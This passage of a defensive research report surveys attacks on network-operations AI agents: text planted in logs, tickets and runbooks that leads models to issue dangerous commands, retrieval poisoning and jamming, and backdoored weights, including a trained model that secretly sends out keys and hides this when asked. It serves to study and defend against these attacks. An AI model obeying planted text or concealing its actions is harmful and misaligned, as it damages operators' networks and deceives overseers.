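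When the instructions allowed repairs, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8% and GPT-4o in 52.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued it word for word, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials, compared with none in 50 trials on harmless records, so the planted text still influenced it. In one case Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting if the test software had not intercepted it.

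GPT-4o's 52.5% here is well below its 96% in AIOpsDoom, but the two figures measure different things. Shah counted only exact copies of a fixed command, while Pasquini and colleagues counted any remedy that amounted to the attacker's goal. They also adapted the text to each target.

A low success rate also gives limited protection, because an outsider can write to a log as often as they like. Claude Opus 4.6 copied the planted command in 8.8% of trials. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.912¹⁰, or about 60%. Real attempts are not independent, because some texts work far better than others, so the attacker's chances depend largely on finding an effective text.

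Telling the models to investigate and report without executing any fix reduced the rate to 30% for Llama and to less than 2% for the other seven. Agents that only report can still mislead. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, without tools, as an assistant to security analysts on synthetic attack logs, with the planted text in the record of the attack itself.

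When the text imitated the end of the log and a final verdict, 96% of the model's summaries omitted the attack, downplayed it or concluded that no action was needed. None of these summaries was explicitly labelled "benign", so a monitor that looked only for that label would have missed them all. When the text invoked the authority of a security administrator, the model classified 68% of attacks as harmless. Pandey and Bhujang tested one small model and warn against generalizing the figures to all models.

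### How AIOpsShield removes outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which replaces outsiders' text in telemetry before the agent reads it. It relies on three features of telemetry: an application produces a limited set of record types, most of them have a fixed structure, and the words a visitor typed are rarely needed to find a fault.

Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield runs the attack's crawler and fuzzer against the application with a harmless marker in place of the attack text. It then searches all logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Any field that contains the marker is one an outsider can write to. For loosely structured records, an LLM writes a pattern that separates that field from the rest. The software tests the pattern on several random strings and has the LLM try again if the pattern fails. For strictly structured records,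 ordinary code derives the pattern. The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 patterns.

At runtime, AIOpsShield replaces each value that comes from an outsider with a label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can see that one user name caused 400 failures without seeing the name. Engineers can still read the original records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that storing all the telemetry an agent reads is expensive, and recommends keeping identifiers, hashes (short fingerprints of the data) and pointers to the originals.

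None of the attacks succeeded when Pasquini and colleagues repeated them with AIOpsShield in place. To test whether the agent lost useful information, they had a Flash agent on GPT-4.1 handle twelve faults, three times each, with no attacker present. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. The test was not very sensitive, because the agent failed five of the twelve tasks every time, with or without AIOpsShield. The tasks also covered only a few kinds of fault, such as wrong port settings and missing database users. A fault triggered by only one unusual input would be harder to diagnose if the agent saw a label instead of the input.

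AIOpsShield protects only the fields identified during setup, and a software update can add new ones. Pasquini and colleagues concede that it may fail on records with no regular structure, and that it doesn't help against attackers who tamper with the agent's tools or its other sources. They argue that defenders can find the fields more easily than attackers, who usually can't read the source code.

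Marking untrusted text instead of removing it was less effective in a different setting. Pandey and Bhujang put each log field between tags and told the model that the contents were data, not instructions. The text that imitated a verdict still distorted 75% of summaries. Adding a filter for suspicious words reduced the share to 27%.

A third approach is to restrict which fields can guide the investigation. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an agent that investigates intruders in cloud storage. The agent groups related events using only fields that the cloud provider generates, such as the identity and source address, and not fields that a client wrote. The paper also specifies that software should shorten and escape client-written fields before the model sees them, but the prototype does not do this.

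### Overloading the agent and falsifying its history

An attacker can damage telemetry without writing any text. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built a prototype agent that captures network traffic, tracks performance and looks for attacks. They then attacked it in two ways.

The paper's overload test replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack, which tries to exhaust a system's resources, at 10,000 packets per second. The agent normally updated its measurements every 7 to 8 seconds, but under load the interval grew to more than 13 seconds. The paper also describes the slowdown as "about 13 times", but 13 seconds is less than twice the normal interval. At the example provider, a delay of a few seconds would matter little during a ten-minute check on a change. A longer delay could leave the agent with out-of-date counters when it decides whether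 to confirm the change, and an attacker could cause that delay without any access.

In the other test, Zambare and colleagues added 20 false reports of severe attacks to the agent's history file, which the agent uses to decide how long to capture traffic when something looks wrong. With a genuine or empty history, it chose a reasonable time, such as 34 seconds. After the tampering, it captured for much longer, which produced a very large file, slowed detection and used up processor time and memory. The researchers don't report the longer capture time or how much detection slowed.

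The attacker in that test needs write access to the agent's file, which AIOpsDoom's attacker does not have. The false history contains old measurements, but it is part of the agent's memory rather than its live telemetry. Everything ran on a single machine, and Zambare and colleagues described the paper as under review when they posted it in August 2025. The tests show that the two paths exist, but not how much damage they would cause in a production system.

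### Comparing metrics, traces and logs

The provider has to compare a count with other measurements to catch a false one. Bilal and colleagues describe a cross-signal consistency check, in which software derives comparable features from metrics, traces and logs and measures how far they differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold set on clean data, the software treats the evidence as suspect. The integrity test in their execution gate could use the result.

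In a simplified version, the provider estimates the share of a customer's mail connections that failed in the last five minutes. Let m be the estimate from metrics, t from traces and l from logs. The discrepancy is the largest gap between any two:

D = max(|m − t|, |m − l|, |t − l|)

The numbers below are invented. Suppose D was 0.05 or less in 99% of past five-minute periods with no known tampering, so the provider sets the threshold at 0.05.

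| Situation | m | t | l | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Accept |
| An attacker adds false failures to the log | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Reject |
| An attacker tampers with the server that collects all three; the true share is 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Accept |
| An outsider causes real failures and plants a false explanation | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.03 | Accept |

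Bilal and colleagues warn that correlated sensors can agree and still be wrong, and the tampered collector is an example. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of corrupting each of three independent sources, the chance of corrupting all three would be one in a thousand. If all three pass through one server, and the attacker has a one in ten chance of corrupting that server, the chance is one in ten. The provider gains more from a measurement taken elsewhere, such as the neighbouring router's count of packets it sent towards router 47, than from a third reading from the same device.

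The last row is AIOpsDoom, in which the errors really happened and only the explanation was false. The errors would be consistent across every signal, so the consistency check would have accepted the evidence in the most thoroughly measured attack. AIOpsShield stops that attack but has no effect on a false count, so a provider that depends on telemetry needs both AIOpsShield and the consistency check.

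A threshold that clean data exceeds 1% of the time would reject good evidence about three times a day for each customer it covers, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but it would also let an attacker move one signal further without being detected.

### What carries over to routers

Pasquini and colleagues, Shah, and Pandey and Bhujang worked with web, cloud or security logs, not router logs. *NetInjectBench* (2026) does test indirect prompt injection against network operations agents. We have to infer how far the telemetry results apply to the example provider, based on what routers record and who determines the contents.

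| Record | What an outsider can influence | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Failed login | The attempted user name | Free text |
| Packet matched by an access-list rule | Addresses, port numbers, timing | Numbers within fixed ranges |
| BGP event | Address blocks and lists of autonomous systems, if the outsider runs a neighbouring network | Numbers in a fixed format |
| Flow record | Addresses, ports, amount of traffic | Numbers |
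| Interface or rule counter | How fast the total rises | One number |

Planted text is most likely to enter through the attempted user name. Pasquini and colleagues observe that systems typically record it for failed logins, and Pandey and Bhujang include it among the fields that attackers control. The provider can mostly prevent this with an access list on the routers' login sessions that keeps strangers on the internet from reaching the login prompt. A router may also truncate long names, which would make an attack harder, but the garbled text in HotelReservation still worked most of the time.

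Removing values that outsiders supply would work well for user names, which an engineer rarely needs for a diagnosis. It would work badly for BGP records, because the neighbour's route is often the fault, and an agent that saw only "Network#7" could not tell the engineer whom to call. BGP fields also hold numbers rather than sentences, so there is little reason to hide them. The provider could find its own text fields the way AIOpsShield does, by attempting logins on a test router with a harmless marker as the user name and searching the collected telemetry for it.

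Counters and flow records can't hold an explanation or an instruction. *eX-NIDS* (2025), which uses an LLM to explain alerts about suspicious traffic, describes flow attributes as structured data rather than natural language. It gives the LLM definitions of the fields so that the model does not misread their meaning or units. An attacker can still mislead the agent through the values. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which someone falsely reports failures for a secure software library and successes for a malicious one until an agent recommends the malicious one. It suggests checking whether a single source accounts for most of the bad results, such as 90%.

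An outsider can raise a router's counters but can't lower them. Suppose the "deny" rule on router 47 normally matches 40 packets a minute. Anyone who sends the router 1,000 matching packets a second raises that to about 60,000 a minute. The count is accurate, but an agent may mistake the traffic for a customer's blocked mail and propose opening the access list. Checking the source addresses would help, although an attacker can forge them on packets that need no reply.

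Hiding a fault is much harder than faking one, because the attacker has to control the router, the collector or the connection between them to make a failing link look healthy. Bilal and colleagues note that compromised devices may inject misleading logs, counters or protocol events. An outsider can provoke an unnecessary change through telemetry alone, but needs a foothold inside the network to make a harmful change look successful.

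The experiments cover these two dangers unevenly. Pasquini and colleagues measured the outsider's attack in 180 trials on web applications. Neither they, nor Shah, Pandey and Bhujang, nor Zambare and colleagues tested an agent that reads falsely healthy counters after a change. None of them reports a rate for data leakage through telemetry, although data theft was among the goals of the attack texts used by Shah and colleagues.

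## Experiments on injected tickets, runbooks and retrieved documents

Customers of the example provider can reach the agent more directly through tickets than through telemetry. *NetInjectBench* measures how often text planted in a ticket or similar document leads a network operations agent to choose a dangerous tool. Its tasks involve packet loss, unstable BGP sessions, blocked firewall traffic and access requests, so they are closer to the provider's work than the web and cloud experiments on telemetry. However, the models it tests are small, so its rates are more informative alongside those for larger models.

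### Scenarios, tools and the unsafe tool-action rate

Each of the 130 scenarios gives the agent a legitimate task from an operator and one document, such as a ticket note, a monitoring alert, a runbook excerpt or a message from the engineers' chat. The agent answers with a single tool call. The scenarios fall into four groups:

- 40 benign scenarios, with nothing hostile in the document.
- 40 weak attacks, in which the document openly tells the agent to ignore policy or skip approval.
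- 40 strong attacks, in which the document makes a false claim of authority, for example that a manager has approved the change, that a new version of the runbook requires it, or that a vendor has ordered it.
- 10 approved changes, in which the agent should change the configuration because the trusted approval record allows it.

The agent has six mock tools at four levels of privilege. Each tool only logs the call. Reading telemetry, fetching logs and searching runbooks are low-risk reads. Querying the topology is a sensitive read because it reveals the network's internal structure. Opening an incident ticket is a low-risk write, and applying a configuration change is a high-impact write.

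The researchers ran the scenarios on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have seven or eight billion weights each. The 80 attack scenarios gave 240 attack runs. They then calculated the unsafe tool-action rate:

UTAR = (1/N) × Σ Uᵢ

N is the number of completed runs, and Uᵢ is 1 if the action carried out in run i was unsafe and 0 otherwise. A configuration change without verified approval is unsafe, as is a topology query in scenarios where the attacker wants that information. The rate includes only actions carried out after any defence has intervened, so it can be zero even if the model proposed an unsafe action in every run.

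### How seven versions of the agent performed

With no defence, the agent took an unsafe action in 198 of the 240 attack runs but in only 2 of 120 benign runs, so the planted text accounts for nearly all of the difference.

| Defence | Weak attacks | Strong attacks | All attacks | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety prompt | 13.4% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
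| Safety prompt, repeated after the document | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% | Not tested |
| Marked text | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second model call as judge | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Change tool blocked | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Gate that checks approval records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The safety prompt states that documents are untrusted and that high-impact tools need trusted approval data. Marked text puts the document between delimiters, with an instruction to use it only as evidence. The judge is a second call to the same model, which is given the task and the proposed action but not the document.

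These defences all depend on the model, and false claims of authority weakened every one of them. With the safety prompt, strong attacks succeeded almost three times as often as weak ones. Shah found the same pattern in cloud logs. GPT-4o resisted a crude override in all five trials, but issued the planted command in all five trials where the text cited an invented procedure number. Genuine tickets and runbooks also cite procedures, so a rule against suspicious wording will not catch this kind of attack.

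The averages also conceal large differences between models:

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 58.8% | 92.5% |
| Safety prompt | 63.8% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Marked text | 48.8% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Second model call as judge | 28.8% | 0% | 1.3% |

Without a defence, Qwen and Mistral were almost equally vulnerable, but the same safety prompt cut Mistral's rate by about nine tenths and Qwen's by only a third. Of the 24 unsafe actions that got past the judge, 23 were Qwen's. The judge was also Qwen, so the model that was easiest to steer was checking its own proposals. A provider that changes its model has to repeat these tests, because a prompt that protected the old model may do little for the new one.

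### Blocking the change tool leaves topology data exposed

Taking the change tool away from the agent reduced the unsafe rate to 5%, lower than any defence that relied on the model. It also blocked all 30 approved changes. A provider could accept that for an analyst, which only diagnoses faults, but the example provider bought its agent partly to draft and apply changes such as the one on router 47.

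All 12 unsafe actions that remained were topology queries, from the scenarios in which the attacker wanted sensitive information. In that category, the agent failed in 100% of runs with the change tool blocked, the same as with no defence. The safety prompt hardly helped here, as 11 of the 12 runs still ended in a forbidden query. Over the same set of attacks, it reduced unsafe configuration changes from 186 to 50. The difference is probably because the prompt set conditions for high-impact tools, which don't include topology queries.

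Twelve runs are very few, but a rule about writing has no effect on a tool that reads, regardless of the number of runs. For the provider, topology data is part of configuration state, and it can leak through an agent that has no permission to change anything. The provider should therefore control who and what may query this data separately from the right to change routers. For example, it could let the agent see only the neighbours of the router named in the alert.

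### The gate that checks approval records

The execution gate in *NetInjectBench* is ordinary code. When the model proposes a configuration change, the gate looks up the approval record and lets the change through only if all of these hold:

1. The record's status is approved.
2. The maintenance window is open.
3. The proposed tool is the approved tool.
4. The target device is the approved device.
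5. The proposed edit is the approved edit.
6. The record has a change-request number.

If any check fails, the gate substitutes a safe action, usually fetching logs. A ticket with a false claim that a manager has approved a change to router 47 fails because the change-management system contains no such approval. If the provider has approved a "permit" rule for the mail servers and a hostile note leads the agent to widen it, the edit no longer matches the record. In another test, the gate allowed all 10 valid approval records and blocked all 90 altered copies, in which one or two fields were wrong.

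The gate produced no unsafe action in 240 attack runs. The researchers give a 95% upper bound of 1.58% for the underlying rate, using the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. With zero failures in n runs, the bound simplifies to:

z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (240 + 3.84) ≈ 1.58%

Here z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The formula assumes independent runs, but the runs repeated the same 80 scenarios on three models. With n = 80, the bound would be about 4.6%.

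Both numbers are weak evidence of how a gate would perform in service. The gate follows fixed rules, and no attack scenario came with a valid approval, so only a programming error could have made it fail. The 30 approved changes it let through are more informative than the zero successful attacks, because a gate that blocked everything would also have stopped every attack.

The gate intervened in 82.5% of attack runs, the same share in which the undefended agent had acted unsafely. The planted text steered the model as often as it did without the gate, which intervened only afterwards. Engineers would still receive a misleading proposal or diagnosis, and the researchers acknowledge that their rate does not count these.

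The result also depends on the stated assumption that attackers cannot alter the approval records, since a forged record would pass every check. The gate does not check whether an approved change is a good one. If a false runbook leads the agent to draft a harmful rule and the engineer on duty approves it, the gate lets the rule through because the approval record is genuine.

Another limit is that each scenario ends after one tool call. The gate's preferred substitutes for a blocked change are fetching logs, reading telemetry and searching runbooks, all of which can return more text or data that an outsider has influenced. An agent that keeps working could therefore read a second planted document. The researchers leave such sequences to future work, along with real tickets, larger models and a wider set of tools than the six mock ones.

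### How larger models resist planted instructions

Larger models do much better, although none of those tested resisted every attack. He and Zharmagambetov (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to steer 13 frontier models. The attacks covered 41 scenarios in which the models called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

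If the attempts had been spread evenly, each model would have faced about 21,000, and a rate of 0.5% would still mean roughly 100 successful attacks. The 0.5% figure averages strong and weak attempts, so it isn't the chance that a given hostile ticket will work. Text written for a particular kind of agent can succeed far more often, as AIOpsDoom did against older models. In Shah's tests, planted log entries steered Gemini 2.5 Pro about six times as often as the competition's attempts did.

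The comparison between models is more useful than any single rate. The two Claude models in Shah's tests also issued the planted command least often. Choosing a more resistant model makes an attack through tickets less likely to succeed, but nobody has measured these models' resistance on network tasks where they have a change tool.

The small models in *NetInjectBench* are still relevant to some operators. A provider that runs a small model on its own servers to keep customer data on site has a setup much like the researchers'.

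### How a planted document reaches the agent

*NetInjectBench* gives each document directly to the model. A deployed agent has to retrieve documents first, so a malicious ticket among thousands has no effect until a search returns it.

A common way to search is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software converts every passage in the document store into an embedding, which is a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the agent's query q in the same way and scores each passage d by how well the two lists match:

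sim(q, d) = e_q · e_d

Here e_q and e_d are the two lists, and the dot means multiplying them number by number and adding the results. The software puts the k highest-scoring passages into the model's input, where k is often 3 or 5. Anyone who can add a passage can try to make it score high enough to be included.

Retrieval poisoning means planting documents that change the agent's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) showed that a planted passage must meet two conditions. The search must return it for the attacker's chosen question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. The passages had one part for each condition. The first closely resembled the question, and the second was a short false account written by an LLM.

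PoisonedRAG tested an attack that planted five passages per target question in three stores of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts collected from Wikipedia and the web. The attacker could not see the store, the search software or the model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the 100 target questions on the three stores. Across the eight models tested under these conditions, the lowest rate was 88%.

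Zou and colleagues also tested each half of the method separately on the first store. Passages that only copied the question nearly always reached the model but produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time. Passages with only the false account reached the model about half the time and produced that answer in 69% of cases. Planted instructions to give a certain answer, a form of indirect prompt injection, succeeded in 62%. False statements worked better than instructions, as they did in the telemetry experiments.

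The high rates come partly from the set-up. The attackers planted five passages, as many as the search returned. On the first store, about 4.8 of the five returned passages were planted on average, so the model rarely saw accurate information. An agent searching the provider's tickets and runbooks would usually see the planted passage beside genuine ones, unless the attacker had filed several tickets.

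Two newer papers differ on how far these results carry over. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack that needs one document, written as an update to existing knowledge rather than as an instruction. A false revision to a runbook would have this form. *Confundo* (2026) finds that existing attacks work only when documents are indexed without preprocessing, as short ones are. Practical systems cut long documents into chunks, which can separate the text that gets a document retrieved from the text that misleads the model. Chunking would therefore give the provider some protection against poisoned runbooks but little against poisoned tickets, because most tickets are short enough to stay whole.

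### One planted rule among sixty

A provider typically has dozens or hundreds of runbooks. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on a store of that size. Its system controls a simulated military network of drones and ground robots. For each operator command, the system retrieves the three closest matches from 60 operating rules and passes them to the model that assigns the vehicles.

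The attackers in this experiment could add rules but not edit existing ones, and they did not know what the operators would ask. They filled a false rule with words that appear in most commands, such as vehicle types and the names for checkpoints. For 17 of 20 commands, this rule was among the three returned. A rule only had to rank in the top three to reach the model. For one command the false rule came first, scoring 0.8436 against 0.8315 for the best genuine rule, and for another it came third with 0.8310. With five planted rules, the attackers took an average of 2.65 of the three places.

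Solanki and colleagues counted a command as compromised if any planted rule reached the model. They did not measure how often the model then made the wrong decision, so the 85% covers only the first of Zou and colleagues' two conditions.

The experiment still matters for the provider because tickets, runbooks and alerts share a narrow vocabulary. They all mention routers, interfaces, packet loss and access lists, so one document written in those terms could turn up in many searches. The attacker needs write access. Customers can write to tickets but not to runbooks, so their text reaches a runbook only if an engineer copies it there.

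The paper also describes a filter for planted rules. Each genuine rule belongs to one of three categories (workflow, rules of engagement, or vehicle capabilities), while the planted rules lie about equally far from all three. The filter checks for this pattern and also uses a standard anomaly detector. It kept every planted rule from reaching the model at all the poisoning levels tested, and added 7 milliseconds per command. The planted rules show this pattern because the attack tries to match every query. A rule aimed at a single category would probably not show it, though fewer searches would retrieve that rule. The filter could also remove genuine documents that cover everything, such as a general troubleshooting guide in a provider's store.

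### Planted documents that make the agent refuse

A jamming attack plants a document to make the agent decline to answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, added one such "blocker" document per question to a store of web or Wikipedia texts. They counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before they added the document but not afterwards. The attack jammed between 28% and 73% of questions on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, depending on the model, the search software and the kind of refusal the attacker wanted.

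The researchers built the blockers by trial and error, repeatedly changing one piece of the document, asking the system the target question, and keeping the version that brought the answer closest to a refusal. A blocker took 160 rounds on average with 33 versions per round, or about 5,000 questions. A customer of the example provider cannot question the agent or see its replies, so only an insider or someone with access to a copy of the system could use this method. Blockers also rarely worked on models they weren't made for, jamming at most 19% of questions when the researchers moved them between the six models.

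Planting an instruction to refuse in a document requires no trial and error. This jammed up to 90% of questions on some models and fewer than 10% on others, depending on how readily the model followed instructions in documents. There is little evidence on commercial models. Shafran and colleagues optimised blocker documents directly against three of them, with ten questions each, and jammed three questions on GPT-4o-mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

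More than 97% of blockers turned up in the search for their own question and none turned up for any other, so each could affect only one question. To disable the whole agent, an attacker would need a blocker that most searches return, as they did the planted rule in the experiment by Solanki and colleagues, and nobody has tested one. A narrow attack could still hurt the provider, because monitoring systems usually phrase alerts from fixed templates. An attacker who knows the monitoring product can therefore guess what the agent will search for when a particular kind of fault occurs.

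Jamming is hard to notice because operators want an agent to stop and call an engineer when the evidence is poor, and a jammed agent does the same. Models with higher safety scores were more vulnerable, which Shafran and colleagues attribute partly to those models' greater reluctance to give answers that might be unsafe. At the provider, a jammed agent would pass the fault to the engineer on duty, who would lose time but could still repair it. The engineer might find the planted document while searching the same tickets by hand.

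The provider could detect jamming by counting how many faults the agent passes to an engineer. Suppose the agent normally passes on 10% of mail-delivery faults, but one week it passes on 12 out of 20. The expected number is two, so the increase should prompt someone to read what the agent retrieved in those cases.

### Retrieval sources as an asset

Bilal and colleagues describe much of operations work as a search for evidence scattered across work orders, manuals and handover notes. An agent without them would lose most of its usefulness, so the provider can't solve these problems by withholding documents.

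*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) describes a chatbot for ShowNet, a large demonstration network. Its document store held that year's design documents (8,427 lines), the operation guide (1,350 lines) and the previous year's configuration files for 166 devices. The chatbot could also read tickets and send commands to the network's devices. Anyone who could make a similar assistant repeat what it retrieved would learn much of the network's design, even if the provider had locked down the topology tool. The store therefore needs the same confidentiality as the routers' settings.

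Access rights can also be lost when documents are added to the store. *SoK* warns that a search without access controls may return documents the person asking has no right to see. If the provider's agent uses one key to search every customer's tickets, a question from one customer could bring up another customer's addresses or passwords. The search software should apply the requester's access limits before the model sees any results. Shared tickets in which several customers report the same outage would need a separate rule.

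*SoK* also lists the index as a place where poisoning persists. If an engineer deletes a hostile ticket but the index keeps its embedding and text, the agent will keep retrieving it. The provider has to delete the passage from both the ticket system and the index, then check the agent's notes and any runbook someone copied it into.

Old documents can mislead an agent even when no attacker has tampered with them. In Shah's experiment, some of the harmless records were reports of resolved incidents that included the commands engineers had used. Llama 3.3 70B issued a dangerous command in 44% of trials on the harmless records, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%. Opus 4.6 had a similar rate, 15.6%, on the records with planted text, so some of its dangerous commands there may have been unrelated to the attack. A past ticket records what somebody did to a network that has since changed. ShowNet's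 chatbot searched year-old configuration files, which could cause the same problem if the model took them for current settings.

Because tickets and runbooks have different writers, the provider can also limit how many customer-written passages the search returns. Suppose the agent retrieves five passages and a customer files five tickets worded like the alert for router 47. Without a limit, those tickets could take all five places, as the planted passages nearly always did in the experiments by Zou and colleagues. With a limit of one, the other four passages would come from staff. This would not stop an attack that works with one document, as jamming does, and it could hide a second genuine report of the same fault. None of these studies tested such a limit, so the provider would have to try it on its own tickets first.

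## Evidence on model weights, prompts and memory

The model weights, the prompt (standing instructions and tool descriptions) and the memory (notes from earlier work) are already in place when an incident begins, whereas tickets and logs influence the agent only when it reads them. An attacker who alters the weights, prompt or memory can steer the agent even when every ticket and log line it reads is genuine. The evidence on these assets is thinner than the evidence on tickets and logs, and almost none of it comes from network operations.

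### How altered weights hide a behaviour

An attacker who changes a model's weights usually wants it to behave normally nearly all the time. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the result as a rule with two branches:

π(o) = π†(o) if t ∈ o; otherwise π\*(o)

Here o is what the agent observes, π(o) is how it acts on that, π\* is its normal behaviour, π† is the behaviour the attacker planted, and t is the trigger. The trigger can be a fixed phrase, a topic or a date. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) adds the presence of a particular tool and the facts an agent gathers over several steps. Nobody can test every combination of these, so a model can pass all its tests and still contain a backdoor.

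A model can contain a backdoor even if its file format is safe. Some older formats for distributing models allowed a file to contain program code, which ran when someone loaded the model. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent that attack by storing only numbers. But those numbers determine which commands the model sends to its tools, and a backdoored model differs from a clean one only in its numbers, so a scanner that searches the file for code will not detect the backdoor.

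### A model that leaks data only when it has tools

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a model to leak secret keys so they could measure how reliably it would do so. They started from Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion weights, and trained it for about three more hours on one workstation. The model was meant to send a key from its computer to an outside server at the start of a conversation, but only when it had a tool for running commands. All the keys were fake.

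The model behaved as trained in all 45 tests, which covered five tool-calling formats under nine conditions each. In 25 tests it attempted to send the key. In 15 it issued the command, which failed silently because the key, the network or a necessary program was missing. In the other five it had no tool and only answered the user. The original model never attempted the theft in 24 trials, so the extra training caused the behaviour.

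The model issued the command in all 20 trials even when the researchers added system prompts that forbade unrequested commands. When they asked it afterwards what it had run, it did not disclose the theft in any of ten trials. It also solved all 12 of a set of simple chat and coding tasks, compared with 11 for the original model, so its performance would have given a user no reason to suspect it.

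A firewall that blocked everything except DNS lookups also failed to contain the key, which got out through the lookups in five of six formats. The researchers also tested restricting lookups to a list of approved names, a control that a provider can copy. The model still tried to send the key out, but nothing left the test network and the refused requests appeared in a log.

These rates show that someone can make a model like this, but they don't measure how many exist. Haryati and Zychlinski tested one small model with six opening messages, and they controlled both sides of the attack. The example provider also has a simple protection, since its agent does not need a general tool that runs commands. If a backdoored model proposed a harmful router change, the execution gate would still check for an approval record. The gate would not detect a key leaving the agent's own server, because that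 involves no router.

### How few poisoned documents suffice

An attacker may be able to tamper with a model without direct access to its weights, because anyone can publish a web page that a supplier might later collect as training data. Suppliers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web (pretraining), then train it further on smaller, selected datasets to make it a useful assistant or agent (post-training).

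Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred of these documents had no effect, but 250 worked at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

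Souly and colleagues measured a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, before post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then turned them into command-line agents with clean post-training data. The poisoned documents taught the models to download and run an attacker's program. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage in which a developer trains an existing model on examples of a particular job. The backdoor made their agent, which handled retail customers' requests, send user data to an outside server.

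| Stage poisoned | Planted behaviour | Poisoned documents or samples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | None |
| | | 250 | Every model size |
| Pretraining, then clean post-training | Run the attacker's program, rare trigger text | 2,500 | 1.4% (one training run) |
| | | About 500,000 | 10.5% |
| | Run the attacker's program, ordinary trigger text | About 500,000 | 92.7% |
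| Fine-tuning | Leak user data | 40 | 0% |
| | | 80 | 1.0% |
| | | 100 | 97.1% |

The table's percentages from Hu and colleagues are for their largest model, which has four billion weights. A prompt counts as a success if any of 32 tries worked, so an 8% chance of success on each try would be enough to produce the 92.7%.

In the only experiment that followed the backdoor through to a working agent, 2,500 documents produced a 1.4% rate over 32 tries. The table therefore does not support the claim that 250 web pages can take over a network agent. But with 500,000 documents and ordinary trigger text, the rate rose from 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 92.7% in one with four billion. Commercial models are far larger, and Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether the trend continues.

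An attacker has to deliver the rare trigger text, for instance in a ticket. The ordinary trigger text was a company's name inside file paths, which already appears in the victim's own requests, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver it. Filtering out the name would make the agent useless.

Poisoning a model through fine-tuning takes far fewer samples, and the effect is hard to remove. Boisvert and colleagues trained heavily poisoned models further on thousands of clean samples, but the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. In another test, they rewarded a poisoned agent for completing tasks. Its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success stayed at about 99.6%, because an agent that leaks data can still finish the task and earn the reward.

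They also tested a published detector that compares a tuned model's internal activity with a record of normal activity. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless airline customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, largely because the record came from different kinds of work. Monitoring the model's actions is more promising. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a test by Pallakonda and colleagues in which a monitor examined each tool call and caught every instance of one backdoor, with a false alarm rate of 1.73%. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would trigger about 17 false alarms, which an engineer could review.

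A provider can accidentally poison its own model. Developers often train a cheaper model on recorded sessions of a strong "teacher" agent working through tasks. Boisvert and colleagues planted an instruction in the output of one of the teacher's tools, and 200 of the 4,000 training samples included the harmful action it called for. The cheaper model followed the same instruction 17% of the time before training and every time afterwards.

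If the example provider trained a model on its agent's past sessions, a hostile ticket that worked once could create a lasting weakness in the model. Keeping only sessions that completed their task would not prevent this, because the poisoned sessions in this experiment could complete theirs too. The provider would have to check whether each tool call in a session was necessary for the task.

### Public weights need integrity, and tuned weights may need secrecy

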